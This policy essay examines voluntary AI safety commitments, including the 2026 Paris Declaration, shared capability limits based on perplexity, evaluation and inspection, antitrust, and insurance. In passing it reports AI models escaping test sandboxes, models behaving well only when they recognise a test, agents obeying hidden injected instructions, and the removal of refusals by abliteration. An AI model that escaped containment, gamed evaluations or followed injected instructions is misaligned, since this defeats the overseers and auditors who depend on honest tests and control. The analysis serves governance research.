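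Choosing a recipient is mainly a political problem. OpenAI told the AI Office, which had no stated duty to tell Canada, Japan or Bahrain. The declaration allows information to pass between companies and governments, between governments, or between companies. With several routes and no named office, each signatory can assume that another has passed the message on. Nine governments could solve this with little effort if each named one contact and agreed to forward serious reports within a day.

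An earlier case shows why warning signs are worth reporting. In May, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and reached RubyGems, but OpenAI filed no formal report with the EU. The escape was at least a hazard under the OECD's definitions, even if it did no damage. If OpenAI had shared it as a warning sign, other developers and hosts such as Hugging Face would have had about two months to prepare. They might not have stopped the July attack, but they would have known that such escapes happened.

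### No shared limits

Stanciuc reports that CeSIA, the French centre that compared the Hiroshima questionnaire with EU rules, thinks the declaration is too weak to be effective. She also notes that it contains no shared risk limits. This is a serious gap because the rest of the text depends on such limits. In the example of the two agents, the common framework would show that one obeys 30 percent of hidden instructions, but no government or company has agreed that 30 percent is too high. The second developer could publish its result in the correct format, keep a working shutdown mechanism, and still sell the agent.

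Other safety groups were more favourable. LawZero and SaferAI, whose researchers had given the companies' own safety frameworks very low scores, both appear on the Canadian list of signatories. The best defence of the text is that measurement has to come before limits. Ministers in Seoul tried to agree on thresholds before they had a common test, and agreed on none. If developers first publish comparable results, governments will at least be able to debate limits using the same data. A limit not accepted by Google, Meta or any Chinese developer might also put the signatories at a disadvantage without making the most dangerous models much safer.

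That defence would be more convincing if the declaration gave a date for moving from measurement to limits, or even for completing the framework. As it stands, governments could go on improving the tests for years while companies decide which results are acceptable. The versions published by the Élysée and the Dutch government include "verification" among the matters that need urgent results, but only in the introduction, and the Canadian version omits the word. None of the three commitments sets out how anyone would verify them.

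### The Dumfries House Principles and the next deadlines

Google and Nvidia, which had not signed in Paris, signed the Dumfries House Principles, published on 4 December. According to the Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026), the principles came out of King Charles III's meeting with the industry in September and further confidential discussions that the foundation, a British charity, helped to run. The King mentioned "robust debate, and on occasion, disagreement", but because the discussions were confidential, it is hard to know what the companies refused.

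According to LaCasse, the companies agreed that models should be "safe, honest and transparent by design" and that humans should stay in control of them. The Straits Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026) adds that people should remain responsible for the most consequential decisions and that the benefits should be shared fairly. Dumfries House (2026) also describes the approach as environmentally conscious, a concern the Paris text leaves out.

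These are aims, and it would be hard to show that a company had met or broken them. For example, developers can measure how often a model gives false answers in a particular test, but the honesty principle does not specify a test or a required score. The Ditchley Foundation says the principles are not meant to prescribe a system of regulation, and LaCasse found it unclear whether they bind anyone. Google may have found them easier to sign than a promise to publish its findings and build shutdown mechanisms.

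Governments have done little so far to carry out the Paris text. The Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), issued by two of the signatories on 12 November, covers AI security and international governance along with computing power and defence. Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l’IA* (2026) reported after the Paris meeting that Britain wants to take AI standards to the G20 in 2027. That could bring the common framework before the United States and China.

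The first test of the declaration may come from Washington. LaCasse reports that the White House's AI task force and the developers have agreed on deadlines for the September accord. Companies should have internal safety teams and partnerships with outside evaluators by 31 December 2026, and internal controls and independent review committees by 31 January 2027. The consequences of missing these deadlines are unknown. Anthropic and OpenAI signed both texts, so they should soon have outside evaluators under the accord, and they have agreed to publish any non-sensitive findings under the Paris Declaration.

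## What keeps commitments from changing industry practice

The table answers the five questions about a commitment for each of the main instruments.

| Instrument | Who promised | What they promised | Who checks | After a breach | What people found |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OECD and UNESCO principles | Governments | Efforts to make AI safe for everyone it affects | Governments, with OECD and UNESCO staff | Criticism | National strategies, but few companies cite either text |
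| White House pledge, 2023 | 16 companies | Testing, security and disclosure, mostly as efforts | Nobody appointed | Bad publicity | Public evidence of about half the practices |
| G7 code of conduct | Developers that choose to follow it | Efforts to find, reduce and report risks | Companies answer a questionnaire that nobody verifies | Bad publicity | 44 organisations reported, with few figures |
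| Summit declarations, 2023–2026 | Governments | Cooperation, and in Seoul work on shared thresholds | Nobody | Nothing | A network of testing institutes, but no thresholds |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | 20 companies | To set risk thresholds and stop if they cannot stay below them | Each company | Bad publicity | 12 safety frameworks, several since weakened |
| Council of Europe treaty | States that ratify | Risk management and remedies, to protect human rights | National oversight bodies and the other parties | Non-binding recommendations | One ratification; not in force |
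| UN resolutions | UN member states | To avoid AI that violates human rights | Nobody | Nothing | A scientific panel, but no monitoring |
| New Delhi commitments, 2026 | 13 developers | Usage statistics; better tests in more languages | Nobody | Bad publicity | Statistics due by the 2027 summit |
| White House accord, 2026 | Six companies | Four layers of control over frontier models | An outside auditor or evaluator that reports to the board | No penalty announced | First deadline on 31 December 2026 |
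| Paris Declaration, 2026 | Nine states and about ten companies | Common tests, published findings, means of shutdown | Nobody | Nothing | Too early to tell |
| Dumfries House Principles, 2026 | Five companies | Safe, honest models under human control | Nobody | Nothing | Too early to tell |
| EU Code of Practice | 21 companies | Measurable risk limits, incident reports | The EU's AI Office | Fines or a recall, if the company also broke the AI Act | Requests for information, but no fines yet |

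Only the EU's Code is backed by an outside body that can demand evidence and punish a breach, and that body's powers come from the AI Act, not from the companies' signatures. Elsewhere, states and companies mostly check their own compliance. Basu summed up the White House accord's approach to checking as "police yourselves".

### Competition between developers

Suppose two companies lead the market, and each can keep to a shared safety limit or race past it. The table shows invented quarterly profits in billions of dollars, minus each company's expected losses from accidents. Company A's profit comes first in each cell.

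| | B keeps to the limit | B races |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A keeps to the limit | 6, 6 | 1, 8 |
| A races | 8, 1 | 3, 3 |

Companies A and B would both rather keep to the limit and earn 6 each than race and earn 3 each. But if B keeps to the limit, A can earn 8 instead of 6 by racing, and if B races, A can earn 3 instead of 1 by racing too. A therefore earns more by racing whatever B does. B is in the same position, and a promise to keep to the limit doesn't change either company's payoffs, so both race and earn 3.

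A penalty changes what a company earns by breaking a commitment. Suppose a regulator fines every company it catches exceeding the limit $4 billion. If it catches every violation, racing against a restrained rival earns $4 billion instead of $8 billion, which is less than the $6 billion from keeping to the limit. If it catches only one violation in four, the expected penalty falls to $1 billion, and racing earns $7 billion. At this penalty, the regulator has to catch more than half of all violations for keeping to the limit to earn more than racing.

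Reliable checking can also deter cheating without a fine, because a company that sees its rival cheat can stop restraining itself. If B notices after one quarter and starts to race, A earns 8 once and then 3 in each of the next three quarters, for a total of 17 over the year, compared with 24 if it had kept to the limit. If B needs the whole year to notice, A earns 32. But the threat of retaliation does little to deter A if A thinks a one-quarter lead would become permanent. AI developers have some reason to think so, since a company whose models speed up its own research could turn a short lead into a longer one.

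Anthropic cited its competitors when it dropped its general promise to pause, and OpenAI's safety framework lets it adjust to what rivals do. Still, a company can pause alone for a while. After an agent escaped from a training sandbox (a closed-off computing environment) in September 2026, OpenAI paused the training and testing of its most capable models and said the pause came "at a real competitive cost" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

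Anthropic's chief executive thinks safety can also be profitable. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them. He says that once a few have done so, the other companies almost always become more interested in that practice. In the example, this would raise the profit from restraint. Amodei concedes that the effect is strongest for the leading company, and that leading also speeds up the whole field.

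This is Amodei's account of his own company, and he was less optimistic two months earlier. His *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) warned of a race to the bottom driven by commercial incentives and called on developers to slow the improvement of their models. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees about the incentives but questions whether the industry should police itself, noting that Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Fauchet (2026) writes in *The AI race needs global rules, not voluntary promises* that "voluntary limits reward whoever ignores them."

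A government could add the penalty that these commitments lack. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House is considering whether to give its accord legal force.

### OpenAI's shared limits and Anthropic's reply

In November 2026 OpenAI proposed that all developers agree on limits to what their models can do. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argued for using perplexity as the common measure. Perplexity is a score for how well a model predicts text it has not seen, and lower is better. A model that always gave the correct next word a probability of one half would have a perplexity of 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely words. Developers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, called loss.

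Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, quotes the central passage of the proposal. Developers would commit not to cross a limit, based on perplexity "and other measurements", until their ability to understand and monitor AI reached a concrete milestone. One such milestone might be a successor to the monitors that read a model's written reasoning. Pachocki expects new "transformative capabilities", though he does not know what they will be, at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.7. That is a perplexity of about 2 if he uses natural logarithms.

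Eight days later, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman wrote that passing each limit should require proof of adequate safeguards. Constantin points out that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check, or what would happen to a company that ignored it. In the two-company example, this is like asking both companies to keep to the limit without changing the profits from racing.

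Anthropic replied by publishing its own loss figures. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) welcomed the idea of shared measures but saw three drawbacks in basing a limit on loss. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, describes the drawbacks.

A limit on loss would miss some gains in capability, because loss reflects only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. It doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards for good results. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's combined measure of capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that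 GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differ little on this measure, though OpenAI released them almost three years apart.

Kaplan's second objection is that a developer can easily make its loss look worse without weakening the model. If the test used computer code, for instance, a company might keep some code out of pretraining and teach it to the model later through reinforcement learning. The company would then earn 8 in the example while appearing, from its published score, to keep to the limit.

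Third, a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce models that act against their developers' intentions. Anthropic has thousands of environments for this training and evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. Anthropic also points out that companies could use the time under a limit to find better training methods, as Lorica reports in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026).

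Loss per fragment also can't be compared directly across companies, because their models split text into fragments of different lengths. Suppose two models predict a page equally well, with a total loss of 450, but one splits the page into 500 fragments and the other into 600. The first has a loss of 0.90 per fragment and the second 0.75. Davidmanheim thinks this difference would make Anthropic's models look closer to a limit than OpenAI's. As OpenAI's staff replied, the problem is easy to correct, for instance by dividing the total loss by the number of characters.

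The argument for using perplexity is that other measures can be gamed too. Davidmanheim thinks perplexity is harder to game than most measures, except through deliberate sabotage. Kaplan would keep it and also track a model's overall capability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research.

Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, want to limit the computing power that companies use to make models more capable, while leaving them free to use more for safety research. A company could relabel a large training run as product development to avoid the limit, so they would count doubtful cases as capabilities work, accepting that this will sometimes penalise harmless projects.

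### No agreed test for "safe"

Even a company that wants to keep its promise may be unable to show that it has. Promises to stop at a threshold depend on accurate tests of what models can do. Open Philanthropy, a funder of AI-safety research, judged in a call for research proposals that such tests were "not on track" for that role. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) later wrote, in the title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that capabilities relevant to AI R&D "are getting harder to measure".

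Part of the difficulty is statistical. To show with 95 percent confidence that a model fails less than once in 10,000 uses, a developer needs about 30,000 consecutive tests without a failure. At that failure rate, a chatbot with 10 million conversations a day would still fail 1,000 times a day. Somebody would have to decide whether that was safe, and the answer should depend on whether a failure means a wrong film recommendation or a wrong dose of insulin.

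The tests must also resemble real use, but models are increasingly able to tell the two apart. Suppose an evaluator gives a model 1,000 tasks. The model recognises 900 of them as tests and behaves well on those, but it misbehaves on 20 of the other 100. The evaluator reports a failure rate of 2 percent. In real use, where nothing suggests a test, the rate could be closer to 20 percent. Volkswagen deliberately built similar behaviour into its diesel cars, using software that detected the conditions of an emissions test and reduced pollution until the test was over. Regulators found out after researchers measured the cars' exhaust on ordinary roads.

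AI evaluators can copy that remedy by basing tests on real tasks and continuing to monitor a model after release, but neither is a complete answer. A company cannot give a model control of a real power grid to see what it does, and monitoring after release finds a problem only when customers are already exposed to it. Pachocki expects models to get better at noticing evaluations and current auditing methods to become less effective, so his proposal depends on a milestone in monitoring.

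### What inspectors would need to see

To check a company's promise to stop at a threshold, an inspector would need the raw test results, including those from tests the company abandoned or repeated. A record of how the company used its chips would show whether it had trained a stronger model that nobody tested. The inspector would also need to know who decided to continue and what the safety staff advised.

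Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee the company's agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Anthropic plans to bring in evaluators from several outside organisations, with access comparable to that of its own risk assessors, to verify its practices, report incidents and monitor these figures. By November 2026 it had begun working with some of them.

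Such evaluators would be much harder to mislead than a researcher who reads public documents. But Anthropic invited them and could ask them to leave. People who share an office for months may also become reluctant to embarrass each other. American bank supervisors, who also station examiners inside the largest banks, rotate them for this reason. Amodei wants future legislation to include embedded evaluators, which would remove the company's power to end the arrangement.

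Companies have understandable reasons to resist inspection. Pachocki writes that publishing even OpenAI's perplexity scores gave competitors a clearer picture of its position. An inspector with full access would learn far more. Each additional person with access to a model's weights is another person a thief can bribe. An inspector's report might also become evidence in a lawsuit. Governments have secrets to protect too, because the same data centre may serve an intelligence agency. Neither the United States nor China would readily let the other's nationals examine it.

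Some of this information can stay at the company. For example, an inspector could run a test on the company's machines and take away only the result. This reduces the risk of leaks, but other governments then have to trust the inspectors more.

### An agency modelled on nuclear inspection

In June 2026, OpenAI called for an international organisation to coordinate action on AI, including slowing frontier development when necessary. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog* reports that Anthropic had said a week earlier that slowing global development would probably be good, if it were possible. The leaders of Finland and Norway later asked UN members to explore a similar institution.

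The usual model is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that states do not divert nuclear material from power stations to weapons. Their work depends on counting that material. Because about eight kilograms of plutonium could be enough for a bomb, they compare a state's records with what they find, seal containers and install cameras.

The nearest equivalent to plutonium in AI is the advanced chip. Training a frontier model takes a huge number of chips in data centres that use as much electricity as a city, and inspectors could count the chips and measure the power. But the same chips can answer customers' questions or train a dangerous model, so inspectors would learn little about their use by counting them. As training methods improve, a given capability also needs fewer chips, whereas the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb does not fall every year. A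 thief can also copy a trained model's weights onto portable drives and leave the original in place.

The nuclear system has also failed in ways that matter for AI. Iraq hid a weapons programme while under inspection, and inspectors uncovered its extent only after the 1991 Gulf War. States then negotiated an additional agreement that gives the IAEA wider access, but joining it is voluntary. North Korea expelled the inspectors in 2002 and tested a bomb in 2006. The IAEA can report violations to the UN Security Council but cannot punish them.

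Fauchet is encouraged that no state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, but fear of retaliation has probably done as much as any agreement to prevent it. A better model may be the bargain that made inspection acceptable, in which states without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them and received help with civilian nuclear power. An AI agency could offer chips or access to models in return for inspection. This would appeal to countries that have neither, but much less to the United States. Amodei wants to keep American export controls on chips for China even while the two countries cooperate on safety. He reports a more modest step between them, a hotline for AI incidents.

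### When a safety agreement looks like a cartel

Competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to limit what they produce, because customers then get worse products or higher prices. An agreement between AI companies to slow the improvement of their models can look like an agreement of this kind.

On 18 September 2026, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, in a federal court in California. They allege an illegal agreement to slow down and are asking for triple damages and an order to stop. AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) covered the filing, and Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, explains its argument. The complaint contains no leaked emails and does not allege that the safety concerns are fake. It relies on public statements:

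1. Amodei wrote that some conversations about safety would need a narrow waiver from competition law.
2. Two days later, Altman said OpenAI would not wait for one.
3. The next day, OpenAI's policy chief confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

The consumers argue that asking for a waiver shows the companies knew the risk. If a court accepts this argument, companies that want to cooperate on safety will have a reason to stop discussing cooperation in public, which would make their commitments even harder to check. The lawsuit may also explain why Kaplan describes OpenAI's limits as ones that companies could adopt "individually", since independent decisions are not an agreement. The consumers, however, treat one executive's essay as an offer and another's reply as an acceptance.

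The companies have asked Congress and regulators for an antitrust exemption that would let them agree on limits. According to the Law360 headline *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, the Trump administration called the request "moat-digging", meaning that it would protect the leading companies from new rivals. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that FTC chair Andrew Ferguson questioned the sincerity of companies that want both more safety rules and the exemption.

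Their suspicion has a precedent. In 1978 the US Supreme Court struck down a rule that kept American engineers from competing on price. The engineers argued that cheap bids would lead to dangerous buildings, but the Court held that competition law did not allow that defence. One of the competition experts consulted for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) cited this case as a reason not to let safety benefits offset harm to competition. Most of the experts opposed an exemption, but many wanted guidance from the authorities, for instance through business review letters, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it intends to challenge a plan. Such a letter would reassure companies about the government, but consumers could still sue.

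A lot of joint safety work probably needs no exemption from competition law. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies have more room to cooperate under existing law than the debate suggests. Agreeing on how to measure a risk or warning each other about an attack restricts competition much less than agreeing on when to release a model. The safest way to limit capabilities is through legislation, because companies would then be obeying a law instead of making a deal with each other. Until such a law exists, the commitments that would change company behaviour most are also the ones that competition law restricts most.

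### Trade agreements and source code

Some trade agreements restrict what a government may inspect. The agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada bars each government from demanding access to the source code of another country's software, or to an algorithm expressed in that code, as a condition for importing, selling or using that software. Governments agreed to such rules because software companies feared that officials would pass their code to local competitors.

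The agreement has an exception for a "specific investigation, inspection, examination, enforcement action, or judicial proceeding", with safeguards against disclosure. A Canadian regulator could therefore ask for the code of a chatbot that had given children dangerous advice. Its legal case would be weaker if it demanded the code of every American model before allowing any to be sold. The CPTPP, a trans-Pacific trade agreement, has a narrower ban that covers mass-market software but not software for critical infrastructure.

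These rules are a smaller obstacle than they may seem. Regulators can learn a lot about a model by testing it from outside, without its source code. It is also unsettled whether source code includes a model's weights, which are numbers produced by training rather than instructions written by a programmer. The EU's AI Act allows the Commission to request source code when it evaluates a general-purpose model. The United States, once the main advocate of these bans, withdrew its support for them in global trade talks in 2023 to leave itself room to regulate technology companies. Negotiators could remove the remaining doubt by adding an explicit exception for AI safety tests.

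### Who is responsible, and who can afford it

Developers make most of the voluntary promises, but much of the harm occurs when other companies deploy their models. When Air Canada's chatbot gave a grieving customer false information about a refund, the airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal disagreed in 2024 and ordered the airline to pay him about 800 Canadian dollars. The ruling gives deployers a reason to check what they buy, but they usually cannot see the training data or prevent the developer from changing the model overnight.

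Responsibility can also disappear when a company modifies a model. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a company that adapts someone else's general-purpose model normally takes on a provider's duties only if the adaptation uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. This spares thousands of small firms that make harmless adjustments. But removing a model's refusals by abliteration takes very little computing power, so a company that did this would normally fall far below that threshold.

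It makes sense to give each duty to the company that can carry it out most cheaply. If 5,000 clinics use the same model, the developer can test it once for dangerous advice on medicines, while 5,000 separate tests would mostly repeat each other. But only each clinic can find out whether the model works with its own patients and records. A contract or law has to specify who tests what, or each company may assume the other did the testing.

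Compliance costs fall hardest on small firms. A 2021 study for the European Commission estimated that a company without a quality-management system would pay between €193,000 and €330,000 to set one up for high-risk AI, and about €71,000 a year to maintain it. The setup cost would be 13 to 22 percent of annual revenue for a firm with revenue of €1.5 million, but less than 0.01 percent for one with revenue of €10 billion. Firms that already have such a system would pay much less. The study also predates the final AI Act, which lets the smallest businesses use a simplified system. Cost can limit voluntary commitments too, because a small firm can avoid it by not signing.

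### Public procurement

Governments buy a lot of software, and they can make a voluntary promise a condition of sale without passing a new law. In July 2025, President Trump ordered US agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles, "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". Contracts must let an agency charge the vendor the cost of removing a noncompliant model. Developers that ignore a summit declaration will take a condition like that seriously. But such conditions reflect the buyer's priorities, and this order covers neither biological weapons nor loss of control.

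The EU has published model contract clauses for public bodies that buy AI, covering risk management, data, human oversight and accuracy. A town council can copy these instead of hiring a specialist lawyer, but it doesn't have to use them.

Cybersecurity offers better evidence that procurement requirements work. Since 2014 the British government has required suppliers on certain contracts to hold a certificate called Cyber Essentials, which covers basic protections such as software updates and access controls. The government reports that organisations with these protections make 92 percent fewer cyber insurance claims. Some of that difference must come from the kind of company that seeks certification. Still, the government specified a short list of controls that a supplier either has or lacks, which nobody has done for "safe" AI.

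The same method could strengthen the White House accord. If federal agencies bought frontier models only from companies that showed them the external auditor's report, a company without one would lose sales. The condition would not affect developers that sell nothing to the government, including most of those that release open models.

### Insurers, investors and customers

An insurer that pays for a client's accidents has a reason to check the client's precautions and to charge careless clients more. Munich Re, a large German insurer, has covered the performance of AI systems since 2018. In 2025, the Canadian start-up Armilla began offering a policy through the Lloyd's of London market that covers losses from underperforming AI, including chatbot errors, once Armilla has assessed the model. For example, the policy could pay for losses caused by a fall in a model's accuracy from 95 to 85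 percent. The client and the insurer must first agree on a test and a threshold for payment. Governments have so far failed to agree on tests and thresholds for frontier risks.

Other insurers are withdrawing from AI coverage. Since January 2026, insurers in the United States have been able to use new standard wording to exclude generative AI from general liability policies. Insurers have few past claims to base a price on, and one faulty update to a popular model could produce thousands of claims on the same day. No private insurer could cover a catastrophe of the scale the Seoul commitments were meant to prevent. Legislators could require developers to carry insurance up to a fixed amount, with the state covering the rest, as the United States has done for nuclear power since 1957. Developers would then pay for some of the risk they create, although a public guarantee for the largest losses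 could make them less careful about preventing those losses.

Investors have more direct access to a company's managers. At Apple's 2024 annual meeting, 37.5 percent of votes supported a proposal for a report on the company's use of AI and its ethical guidelines. The proposal failed, but managers rarely ignore that much support. Such a vote would put less pressure on Meta, because Mark Zuckerberg controls a majority of the votes there.

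Investors can also push companies away from their safety commitments. Gizmodo reports concern that, as Anthropic and OpenAI prepare to list their shares, duties to shareholders will come before safety. However, a listing helps outsiders in one way, because a company that misleads investors about something important can face lawsuits and fines. In 2024 the US securities regulator fined two investment firms a total of $400,000 for false claims about their use of AI. Those cases concerned exaggerated abilities, but the same law would apply if a prospectus falsely stated that independent experts test every model.

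Customer contracts may affect daily practice the most. Since 2023, Microsoft has promised to defend business customers against copyright claims over what its AI products generate, but only if they keep the products' built-in filters on. Developers could offer similar terms for safety, such as paying for the harm an agent causes if the customer has limited the agent's access and kept a human in charge of payments.
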